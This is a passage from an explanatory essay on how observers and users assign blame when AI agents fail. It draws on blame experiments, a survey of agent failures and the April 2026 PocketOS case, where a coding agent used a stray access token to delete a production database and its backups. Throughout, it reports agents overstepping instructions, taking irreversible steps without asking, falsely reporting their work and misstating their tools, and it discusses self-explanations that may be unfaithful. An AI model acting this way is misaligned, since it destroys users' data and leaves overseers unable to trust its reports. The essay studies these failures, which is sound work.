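| Goal and means | AI instructed human | 57 | 87 |
| Goal only | Human instructed AI | 50 | 74 |
| Goal only | AI instructed human | 26 | 94 |

A human received 20 to 40 points more blame than an AI in the same role. The difference was largest when the human or AI hacked the bank on explicit orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from an instruction, whereas they see a person who obeys a criminal order as having chosen to do so. Since AI systems now refuse some requests, people may become less willing to excuse an AI for following orders.

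When the instruction left the means open, participants gave most of the blame to whoever chose hacking, whether human or AI. Because this result holds for both, it is better evidence than the first comparison that choosing the means affects blame. The exact differences are somewhat uncertain because Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for the swapped stories separately, and those participants were about seven years older on average.

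In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 participants each read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash, and they blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. An agent that misreads a date has also made a mistake, unlike an AI that decides to rob a bank, so a user might well judge it more harshly than a human assistant.

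Participants blamed both kinds of driver less for mistakes in complex situations than for mistakes in simple ones. A user can make the same allowance for an agent only if they know the situation was difficult.

### A careless developer and an AI in two parts

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a third party, the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had not done enough security testing. In that version Brown also went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it closely.

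Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, at 77.8 when Brown ordered the hacking and 82.2 when he only asked for money. They blamed Brown about as much as in the story without a developer when he ordered the hacking, but his blame fell from 49.7 to 36.4 when he only asked for money. The AI's blame fell from 73.7 to 68.5, but this change was not statistically significant.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer to the story reduces the blame given to the user but not the blame given to the AI. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The user's blame fell by 13 points, which was only just significant (p = .044), and the AI's fell by 5, but a direct test found no reliable difference between the two falls. The story without a developer also said that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, and the story with a developer left this out. A better comparison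 is with the first study, which used a story without the campaign. The user received 45.0 points there, so the fall was about 9 points.

The result is relevant to delegation because Brown had gone shopping and left the AI to work alone, against the developer's expectations. Participants still blamed him less than either of the other two parties. The story introduced the trip and the careless developer together, so the effect of the trip on his share of the blame can't be isolated.

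The last experiment divided the AI into two components. A language model interpreted Brown's request and turned it into a plan, and an "agentic tool" with access to the necessary resources carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants gave 79.3 points of blame to the tool, 69.9 to the language model and 28.2 to him. The two components averaged 74.6, almost the same as the undivided AI had received, but dividing the AI lowered Brown's blame by 21 points, or by 17 compared with the first study.

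When Brown had ordered the hacking, he received 92.9 points, the language model 48.1 and the tool 49.7, so naming the components did not reduce his blame. Carro and Lagnado also report that dividing the AI into components lowered its rating as a cause from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the language model's rating alone, and the average for the two components is 73.5.

These experiments suggest that people assign each contributor less responsibility when a story names more of them, even if the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. Readers of a failure report might therefore blame the user less for the same request if the report lists a planner, a browser tool and a payment service than if it mentions only "the agent".

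### When the AI cannot bear the fault

Participants in the bank experiments could blame the AI as much as they liked, but a court or employer seeking payment for the damage cannot. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an AI's share of the fault when people may not assign it any. They asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in invented $100,000 lawsuits over accidental harm. Each person judged two of four stories.

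In one story that closely resembles a delegated task, a restaurant owner shares a web server with a neighbour who runs an electronics store. He gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, but doesn't mention that the server also holds the neighbour's files. The AI finds the server full, assumes that old orders no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of the lost data belongs to the neighbour.

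Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company behind it. About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their stories. In the deleted-files story, the AI received some fault in 37% of the answers. One participant gave it 65% because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

In most answers, then, the AI received no fault, even though it had chosen how to free up space. In the bank story it received 74 points. The company's presence cannot fully explain the difference, since participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment still gave the AI 68.5 points when they could also blame the developer. It may also matter that a mistaken deletion is less shocking than a theft. Before dividing fault, the mock jurors had also learned a legal test for it and answered questions about the conduct of the victim,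 the company and the user, but not of the AI. Those questions may have led them to think of the AI as a product rather than a party.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. For a story about a leaked manuscript, three participants had all first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising it to 55%. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%, although the company's own product had been partly to blame.

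Nguyen and colleagues define "blame leakage" as the shift of some of the AI's fault to the victim or the user. If the company should have absorbed all of the AI's fault, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI any fault (73%). But the shares had to add up to 100% again, so even a participant who kept the same relative judgment of the company, the user and the victim would count as leaking blame. When only increases beyond a proportional one counted as leakage, the figure was 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that participants changed their judgment, but the higher one matters to anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee.

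The user's own share rose in about half of the answers, and in about one in six it rose more than proportionally. Observers may blame the agent when discussing what went wrong, but they can shift some of that blame back to the user when somebody has to pay.

The jurors' answers also offer some support for Malle's theory that blame for an accident depends on who should and could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties who had both contributed by accident. In 84% of pairs, participants assigned at least as much fault to the party they thought had more obligation and capacity to prevent the accident. Assigning the shares at random would have produced this result in 58% of pairs. On this theory, a vague request counts against a user who had reason to be more specific. The restaurant owner could have mentioned the neighbour's files, but he had no role in managing the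 server and had never promised to protect its data.

How much fault participants assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to whether they thought the AI systems they use can plan (correlation of 0.12) or feel (0.11). Neither correlation was reliably different from zero.

### Open requests and users who were away

These experiments indicate that observers shift blame from the user to the agent when the user sets only the goal and the agent chooses a bad way to pursue it. Much of this shift is reasonable, since a user who did not choose the harmful step is less responsible for it. But Kim and Hinds's result suggests that people also blame a machine for being autonomous when its autonomy made no difference.

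An instruction can be vague about the means or about the goal. "Generate money quickly" is clear about the goal and leaves the means open, whereas the request for a flight "on Friday" is unclear about the goal itself. An agent that picks the wrong Friday has pursued a different goal from the user's. The bank experiments did not test vagueness about the goal. Observers might be less forgiving of a user who left out something that only the user could know.

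The main limit on all the bank results is that the participants were outsiders who knew everything that mattered. Each story began with confirmed findings from an investigation and explained what the user had asked for and what the AI had decided by itself. Carro and Lagnado did this to leave as little doubt as possible. The mock jurors likewise read a full account of each case, which a user who comes back to a failed task doesn't have.

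People sometimes blame a machine when its mistake harms them. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie miscounted participants' results in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and 65% said afterwards that it was at least partly to blame. However, they could recognize the mistake because the robot made it in front of them and they knew what they had found.

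A user who was away has to guess how much the agent decided for itself, and may guess wrong. In the flight example, suppose the agent rejects every available fare because of the price cap the user has forgotten. The user remembers only an open request to book a flight and concludes that the agent was too fussy, when the user's own rule required the rejections. An observer who had read the rules would probably blame the agent less, as participants did when Brown had told the AI exactly what to do.

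## What agent users report and change after a failed task

Participants in the bank experiments judged a stranger's failure from a complete account. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) instead studied people who delegate their own tasks, looking at the complaints they post and what they do differently next time. The study classified Reddit posts and then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents.

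Mittal and colleagues' results show what users complain about and which remedies they try, but provide much less evidence about whom users blame. The researchers counted only failures they could attribute to the agent, and they did not ask survey participants who was at fault.

### Complaints about agents on Reddit

Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drafted a list of failure categories from 120 posts, used a language model to search for missing ones, and ended with 23 categories. They then used a language model to classify the whole collection. It identified failures in 4,367 posts (2.7%), with 6,623 instances in total.

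Here, an agent fails when it departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out the task, even if it completes the task. For example, an agent fails if it books the right flight but ignores a rule along the way. Being stopped by a broken payment page does not count as a failure. The categories below are the most relevant to blame. The examples come from scenarios that a language model wrote from real posts for the later survey.

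| What the agent did | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Told to fix two errors and touch nothing else, it rewrote large parts of the project |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% | It wiped a whole database, which was not in the plan it had proposed |
| Falsely reported what it had done | 10.3% | It reported writing a document, but the file was empty |
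| Went beyond the task | 7.5% | Told to stay in one folder, it edited files in another |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% | It sent unreviewed code to a shared repository |
| Misstated which tools it had | 3.1% | It denied being able to create calendar events, then created one |

The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. A user who sees an agent working for half an hour knows something is wrong, but often can't tell whether the agent is stuck or a website is slow.

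False reports are especially important for attribution because a user who was away may have little evidence besides the agent's own account. In the calendar example, a user who believes that the agent can't create events will look for a missing permission and blame the environment for the agent's mistake. In another scenario, an agent discussed a research paper as if it had read it, then claimed that it couldn't see the file, which was in the project folder all along. False statements about actions, tools, files and sources made up 17.3% of the instances.

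These shares can't show how often the agent is at fault compared with the instructions or the environment, because Mittal and colleagues left out most other faults. They excluded outages, slow services and tasks the agent wasn't capable of. They also told the classifier to record a failure only when it clearly lay in the agent's behaviour, not the user's. A post saying "I forgot to give it the date" therefore wouldn't count, nor would one about an airline's payment page. A post about an agent that can't operate the airline's calendar would usually be left out too, though most users would call that the agent's fault.

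Some of the remaining failures had more than one cause. In one scenario, an agent processed refunds correctly until the company changed the keys that gave it access to the payment service. The agent mistook the resulting errors for a temporary glitch and manually edited the refund records, so they showed refunds that nobody had paid. Mittal and colleagues classify this as a failure to adapt to the environment, a category with only 0.5% of the instances. The company's change caused the errors and the agent's edits made the problem worse, so a user who blamed either one would be partly right.

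The classifier also missed some failures. Two researchers checked 95 posts. On average across the categories, 95% of the classifier's labels were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures the researchers found. It had already tagged most of the posts in that sample, so it may have missed a larger share in the full collection.

Complaints about agents that didn't follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the instances over the 18 months, while complaints about agents that got stuck, were wasteful or stopped too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them larger tasks. That is plausible, but the shares add up to 100%, so the share of one kind of complaint can fall merely because another kind has become more common.

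### What experienced users remember

The survey, in July and August 2026, first asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind in the study, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced each failure themselves. Across these 365 ratings, every category had at least one participant who recognised it. Nobody had mentioned agents that flatter or apologise too much when asked to recall a failure, but 13 of the 16 people later asked about such agents had encountered one.

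Neither how often people recalled a category nor its share of Reddit complaints had a detectable relation to how many people recognised it. The 13.0% for ignored instructions is therefore a share of complaints, not an estimate of how often agents ignore instructions. Poor recall also makes attribution harder, because a user needs to know whether the agent has failed at similar tasks before to use Kelley's comparisons, and someone who relies on memory will probably overlook many of those failures.

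Users can't recall failures they never noticed. Participants tended to expect more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the categories). They gave the highest severity rating, 4.24 out of 5, to agents that bypass a security control. A user who can't remember any such incident therefore has only weak evidence that none happened.

Participants had experienced the failure in 187 of the 365 ratings, found it plausible without having experienced it in 114, and found it implausible in 64. On five-point scales, those who had experienced the failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than those who only found it plausible, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. Mittal and colleagues connect this to research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience.

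The result has other possible explanations. Participants with experience rated their own most recent incident, while the others imagined how they would react, and the real incidents may have been milder than the imagined ones. The survey also recruited people who use agents often, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on them after a bad failure. The result shows that many users carry on after a failure, but not that going through one makes people more willing to delegate.

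Users who carry on after a failure may still distrust the tool. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models. After a failure, the students checked the output, adapted their prompts or limited what they used the model for. They then found a reason to continue, such as saving time, and repeated the cycle after the next failure. Some kept using tools they distrusted because they feared falling behind colleagues who used them. The students mostly used models to help with writing, summaries and programming rather than handing over whole tasks, but an employee whose team depends on an agent may also keep using it despite distrusting it.

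### Why a remedy is weak evidence of blame

Mittal and colleagues also asked participants what they did, or would do, after a failure. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, discarded the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand. From then on, the participant spelled out the limits of each task and reviewed the agent's changes instead of trusting its summary. They still rated the failure as only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again.

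Changing the instructions was the most common longer-term remedy, at 36%, among participants who had experienced the failure in question. The other main remedies were checking the agent's work and changing its permissions, meaning which tools it had or what it could do without asking. Participants tended to choose permission changes when an agent had overstepped its authority, and checking when it had given a false report. Those who had only imagined a failure favoured permission changes more, and instruction changes and checking less, than those who had experienced one.

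People change what they can control, so the 36% isn't good evidence that users blame their own instructions. A user can edit a request in a minute, but can't retrain the model or repair the airline's website.

Some invented figures show how weak the evidence is. Suppose 20% of users blame their own wording after a failure and 80% blame the agent. Nearly all of the first group (90%) rewrite their instructions, but so do 60% of the second, because they have few other options. The share of rewriters who blame their own wording is then

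(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.27.

Almost three quarters of the people who rewrote their instructions would still think that the agent was at fault.

Users' changes are also an uncertain guide to what they blame because some agents fail by breaking an explicit instruction. If a user told an agent to change two lines and it rewrote the project, repeating the rule in capital letters is an attempt to get the agent to obey, and hardly an admission that the first version was unclear. Researchers would have to ask users what they blame and what they changed as separate questions.

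### Users who blame the prompt

Some people do blame the prompt. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented conversations with ChatGPT. In one, the AI insulted a person who had asked for encouragement. In another, it recommended a hotel inside a volcano while helping to plan a holiday in Hawaii.

Interviewees found fault with the human as well as the AI in every conversation, often for arguing with the AI instead of walking away. The more knowledgeable users frequently blamed the person's prompting, and one said the person "did not give clear parameters" for what she wanted. Banks doesn't report how many blamed the prompting.

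Experience with AI may therefore make people quicker to suspect the prompt, even when the prompt isn't to blame. Banks wrote the conversations so that the AI would behave badly, so an unclear request is a poor explanation for an insult from it. The holiday conversation is less clear-cut, because some interviewees criticised the AI for not following up properly on a vague prompt. The flight request without a date involves the same chain of causes.

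These interviewees, like the readers of the bank stories, were blaming somebody else's prompt. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often blamed their own shortcomings for a problem even when it lay with the tools, the opposite of what self-serving bias would predict. In the study, 76 developers worked on a 25-minute programming task, some with AI assistants and some without, and 14 were interviewed afterwards. One said that ChatGPT is always right, so if the output is wrong, "I must've messed up the prompt". Another ran into a problem with AI-generated code and spent three minutes checking whether the laptop was broken.

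The first developer blamed the instructions and the second blamed the environment, and neither suspected the AI. Wu and colleagues connect this to the impostor phenomenon, the belief that one's success is undeserved. Some of the developers also felt guilty about relying on AI at all. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), an earlier comparison of two assistants that help people use software, also reports that users blamed themselves for the assistant's flaws.

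Neither study gives a rate, so this could be a common habit or a few memorable remarks. Most of Wu and colleagues' participants came from university courses, and people early in their careers may doubt themselves more than experienced engineers do. The participants also used assistants whose output they could read and run immediately. A user who comes back to a failed booking sees less and could suspect their own request even more readily, because it is the only part of the process they remember in full.

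The prompt is also easy to blame because, after any failure, the user can think of a detail to add or a rule to state more firmly. If the revised prompt works, that seems to confirm that the original wording was at fault.

### The retry problem

An agent may behave differently each time it runs, so a successful second attempt can mislead the user about why the first one failed. Suppose an agent completes a certain booking 60% of the time, however the user words the request. After one failure, the user rewrites the request and tries again. The second attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding, and if it does, the user will naturally conclude that the rewriting helped, even though the original wording was just as likely to work.

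Persistence makes the illusion stronger. If the user keeps rewriting until the booking goes through, the chance of success within three further attempts is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

About 94% of such users would soon have a prompt that appears to work, and many would credit the last change they made. Some would add that change to their standing rules. Rules that never helped can pile up this way, and one may cause a later failure, as the forgotten price cap did in the flight example.

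The user can learn more by running the old prompt again. Suppose that after the first failure the user considers two explanations equally likely. One is that the wording makes no difference and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. The other is that the old wording was bad, and the agent succeeds 10% of the time with it and 90% with the new wording.

| Result | Chance if the wording makes no difference | Chance if the old wording was bad |
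|---|---|---|
| The new prompt works | 60% | 90% |
| The old prompt works when run again | 60% | 10% |

A success with the new prompt raises the probability that the old wording was bad from 50% to only 60%, because the new prompt was likely to succeed whether or not the old wording was bad. Running the old prompt again would give the user better evidence than the success that convinced them. If the old prompt works this time, the probability falls to 20%. If it fails again, the probability rises to about 77%.

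Rerunning the old prompt a few times would show whether the first failure was bad luck or had a lasting cause. Like Kelley's consistency check, this doesn't show where the cause lies, so the user also has to run the new prompt several times. Small numbers of runs can mislead here as well. If both prompts have a true success rate of 60% and the user runs each ten times, the new one will still succeed at least three more times than the old one about one time in eight.

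The user should also alternate the two prompts instead of testing one today and the other tomorrow. Otherwise a website may recover between the tests, or the provider may fix a hidden fault in its service, and the user will wrongly credit the new wording. The user should also change only one thing at a time. The participant who began both spelling out the limits of each task and reviewing every change could not tell which had helped.

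Hardly anyone will do all this for one flight, especially since the agent must stop before the payment page each time or it could buy several tickets. Repeated testing makes more sense for a task the agent does every week. For a single booking, the user can accept that the second attempt worked without concluding anything about the first prompt.

### Requests that leave something out

Wording may still matter. Mittal and colleagues regard incomplete instructions as unavoidable in delegation, because a user who specified every step would hardly be delegating. But neither they nor the interview studies measured how often a vague request makes an agent fail.

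The Reddit categories give only a rough idea of where vague requests could matter. Vagueness is an unlikely explanation when the agent broke an explicit instruction. It could contribute when an agent goes beyond the task, takes a serious step without asking or makes a plan the user didn't expect, and these three categories make up 13.5% of the instances. The user in the shared repository scenario had never told the agent to send its code there, but doesn't mention having told it not to. Other users had set clear limits that the agent ignored, such as the one who told it to stay in a single folder, so the 13.5% is not an estimate of how many failures came from vague requests.

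An experiment could measure this by running a request many times with and without one detail, such as a date. If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs with the date and 50% without it, the missing date accounts for 30 of every 50 failures in the runs without it, provided that adding the date never makes a run fail. The other 20 would have happened anyway. The result would depend on the agent, since the omission would reduce the success rate much less for an agent that asked "which Friday?"

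Users can also leave out of their instructions when the agent should stop and check with them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the draft first, and all 20 students objected. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others.

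Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which they define as dissatisfaction because the agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if it did it well. The stakes alone don't explain it. Students were content to let the agent check which version of an assignment was ready to submit, even though the stakes were higher, because they could verify the answer before acting on it, whereas they couldn't take back an email.

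However, regret over a lack of permission is hard to separate from the instructions the user gave. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought that something should have stopped it until a person had reviewed the text. The quality of the work may also have contributed to the regret, since the students rated the email task as less successful (3.70) than any of the others (4.30 or more). Every student did the email task second, so the study can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the order.

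Although the students watched the agent and knew exactly what it had done, it still isn't clear who was at fault. The student could have asked to see the draft, and the agent could have paused before a step that it couldn't undo. The version of OpenClaw in the study also let the agent send email without approval, which is a fault in the environment's permissions. Changing any one of these would have prevented the regret. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts, which would have solved the problem wherever the fault lay.

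## The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026

A coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Several small changes could have prevented the deletion, as with the email OpenClaw sent too early, but the damage was far greater. People soon agreed on most of the events, but not on who was to blame.

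### Nine seconds and three days

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the system that customers don't use, when it found credentials that didn't match. Crane doesn't quote the request the agent was working on, so outsiders can't judge how clear it was.

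The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. This required an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume and its backups. The volume held the production database, the live data that customers relied on. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

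Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

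Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS has all its data again. He explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

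Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, which conflicts with the statements from the customer and the host. Since those two agree, the loss was probably about three days without recent records, plus the work of reconstructing them.

### The case against each party

The agent deleted storage without being asked to, using a token it had not been given for the task. Either step was a good reason to stop and ask. Abdelwahab writes that the agent chose deletion on its own, as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. In the bank experiments, observers blamed an AI most when it chose the harmful means, as this agent did.

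The case against the instructions is less obvious, because PocketOS had given the agent safety rules. One was never to guess. Another, which the agent later quoted, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The agent made the deletion through a request to a hosting company, not through Git, which is a tool for tracking versions of code. The deletion therefore went against the purpose of the rule but fell outside its wording. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes the rule as a ban on destructive commands in general, which makes the violation look clearer than it was.

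A broader rule would still have been only text for the model to read. Crane himself argues that rules in a prompt are advice, and that tokens and services have to enforce the limits. He accuses Cursor of promising more than advice, since its documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production systems. He also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent ran commands despite being told not to run anything. However, Crane doesn't say which of Cursor's optional restrictions PocketOS had switched on.

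Railway let a single mistake do so much damage. It issued a token with far broader permissions than the job needed, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and deleted the backups along with the volume. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard but not one requested by a program.

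Railway had documented this, though it may have surprised Cooper. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee answered that deletions requested by a program were immediate and permanent, and quoted the documentation's warning about this.

PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and hadn't found out what the token could do. It also had no recent backup outside Railway that it could restore on its own. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although Crane calls the warning "buried".

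### Would one change have been enough?

Each of these faults suggests a change. The table considers what each change would have done if everything else had stayed the same.

| Change | Would it have prevented the loss by itself? |
|---|---|
| The agent asks before deleting | Yes, if the user noticed the danger |
| The rules forbid deleting any storage | Only if the agent obeyed |
| Cursor blocks destructive commands | Yes, if the block recognised a request to Railway |
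| PocketOS keeps the token out of the agent's reach | Yes, unless the agent found another one |
| The token works only for domains | Yes, unless the agent found another one |
| Railway requires confirmation | Only if a person had to give it |
| Railway delays every deletion by 48 hours | It would have made the deletion reversible |
| PocketOS keeps a recent backup elsewhere | It would have limited the loss to data newer than the backup |

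Asking the user for permission might not have prevented the deletion, depending on how the agent phrased the question. If the agent believed the volume belonged to the test environment, it might have asked to delete "the staging volume", and a busy user could have agreed. A confirmation step has the same weakness unless it shows which live services use the volume. If the agent can complete the confirmation itself, the step adds almost no protection.

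Not every narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Most of the options Abdelwahab lists restrict a token to a workspace, a project or an environment. PocketOS presumably needed the token to manage domains on its live services, so a token restricted to production could still have deleted the production volume. Crane also wants tokens restricted by operation, and a token that could only manage domains could not have deleted the volume.

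The 48-hour delay is the most convincing change because it doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake. Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes, so the delay would have given him almost two days to reverse it. His customers might have lost service briefly, but not for a weekend. Railway introduced this delay for deletions requested by programs within days of the incident.

Several of these changes would each have prevented the loss, so asking "would the loss have happened without this?" implicates the agent, PocketOS and Railway alike. The formal test for a decisive error identifies the earliest step that would have prevented the loss if corrected. Applying it requires the agent's full log, but Crane published only one command and the agent's later explanation.

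The best change also depends on who is making it. Railway could protect all its customers by delaying deletions. PocketOS couldn't change Railway's service or retrain the model, but it could move a token and copy its data elsewhere.

### How the people involved placed the blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and considered Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. He put off the question of how responsible the model itself was, but stressed that PocketOS had used Anthropic's flagship model, to preempt the reply that it should have bought a better one. Chandler notes that the model, Opus 4.6, had stopped being the flagship in mid-April, but it was hardly a cheap model.

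Crane conceded that he had created the token, that PocketOS had stored it without knowing what it could do, and that the newest backup the company could restore was three months old. He advised other Railway customers to check their tokens and to make sure that Railway's backups were not their only copy. He didn't say in the post that he was at fault, but he had contacted lawyers, which may have made him careful about admitting anything.

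His tone towards Railway changed once the data came back. In his 27 April post, he wrote that he had always loved Railway's service and wanted to work with the company to improve it. The token and the deletion request were still as badly designed, but the damage now looked much smaller.

Critics thought Crane had overlooked his own responsibility. The blogger genxjamerican, in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, agreed that Cursor, Claude and Railway should be held accountable but objected that Crane had left himself out of his timeline. On Railway's forum, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would fix its infrastructure. One reply was that customers should be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". A reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes, although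 Crane's complaint was that he hadn't known he was allowing it.

Railway's statements differ in emphasis. Abdelwahab acknowledged weaknesses in the token setup and the deletion process, and wrote that the incident was not a criticism of agents or the people building with them. Sarah Bedell, who works in marketing at Railway, told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions, which puts most of the fault on the customer's side. She also said that much of the delay in helping Crane happened because a support engineer thought someone was already handling his case.

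After the recovery, Tom's Hardware reported that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their roles in the deletion.

Records of the incident also differ in how they assign responsibility. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of the system, and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. Railway's services appear only in a list of implicated systems. An automatic classifier entered "AI" as the main cause. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which could easily lead readers to blame Anthropic for Anysphere's product.

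Another founder blamed himself for a similar loss. Chandler recounts that in March 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had delegated decisions he should have kept. Yet his remedies were more backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, none of which changed the agent.

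Crane's response, unlike Grigorev's, fits self-serving bias. Two cases are too few to show which response is more common, and Crane had real grounds for complaint. But both men wanted stronger protection in the environment, which is further evidence that we can infer little about whom people blame from the remedy they propose.

### The agent's written confession

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It added that it should have asked first and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this a confession and presented it as the agent "on the record". Futurism warned that his account relied heavily on the AI's own diagnosis.

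Parts of the confession are easy to check against other evidence, and on those points the confession adds little. Railway confirmed the deletion request, Crane knew whether anyone had asked for the deletion, and he could compare the quoted rules with the originals. A complete log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation.

The guess about staging is much harder to check, because two different explanations would have led to the same request. The agent may have assumed that the volume was separate from production, or it may have produced the command without distinguishing the two environments.

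The confession also omits the important step in which the agent searched an unrelated file and used a token meant for something else. It doesn't mention the missing delay or the location of the backups either, though Crane had asked only about the agent's own conduct. Anyone who used the confession to divide the blame would therefore have an incomplete list of what went wrong.

A language model writes such an answer from the text in its context, which here presumably included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question. It doesn't necessarily have access to the process that produced the command. A different model given the same text could probably write much the same confession without having deleted anything.

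Experiments support this doubt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. The researchers knew about the pattern because they had created it, but a user who saw only the explanations would have had no reason to suspect it.

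Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the sum and another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it gave the explanation people usually give, the school method of carrying the one, which did not match what it had done.

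Both experiments show that a model can give a fluent and sensible explanation that is wrong. They used older models on short questions, so they don't show that the PocketOS confession is false. Users also report that agents give false accounts of simpler matters, such as whether a file was written.

Crane could have tested the explanation by rebuilding the staging environment with worthless data and giving the agent the same task many times, with the volume clearly labeled as production in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the volume about as often with the label as without it, a mistaken belief about staging would be a poor explanation. If the label nearly stopped the deletions, the confession would look more credible.

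Even an unreliable confession can lead readers to blame the agent, because it describes the obligation and capacity that Malle's theory requires. The agent wrote that it should have asked, and it listed checks it could have made. It also wrote "I decided to do it on my own", which presents the deletion as a means it chose freely. Without the confession, readers would have to infer all of this from a log.

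Taking the blame may also improve people's opinion of an AI agent. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), Mahmood, Fung and colleagues had 37 people judge AI agents that made mistakes and apologised in different ways. Participants rated agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. The study was small and didn't test whether the apology made anyone else seem less at fault, but it suggests that a user could blame an agent for a failure and still think better of it for admitting fault.

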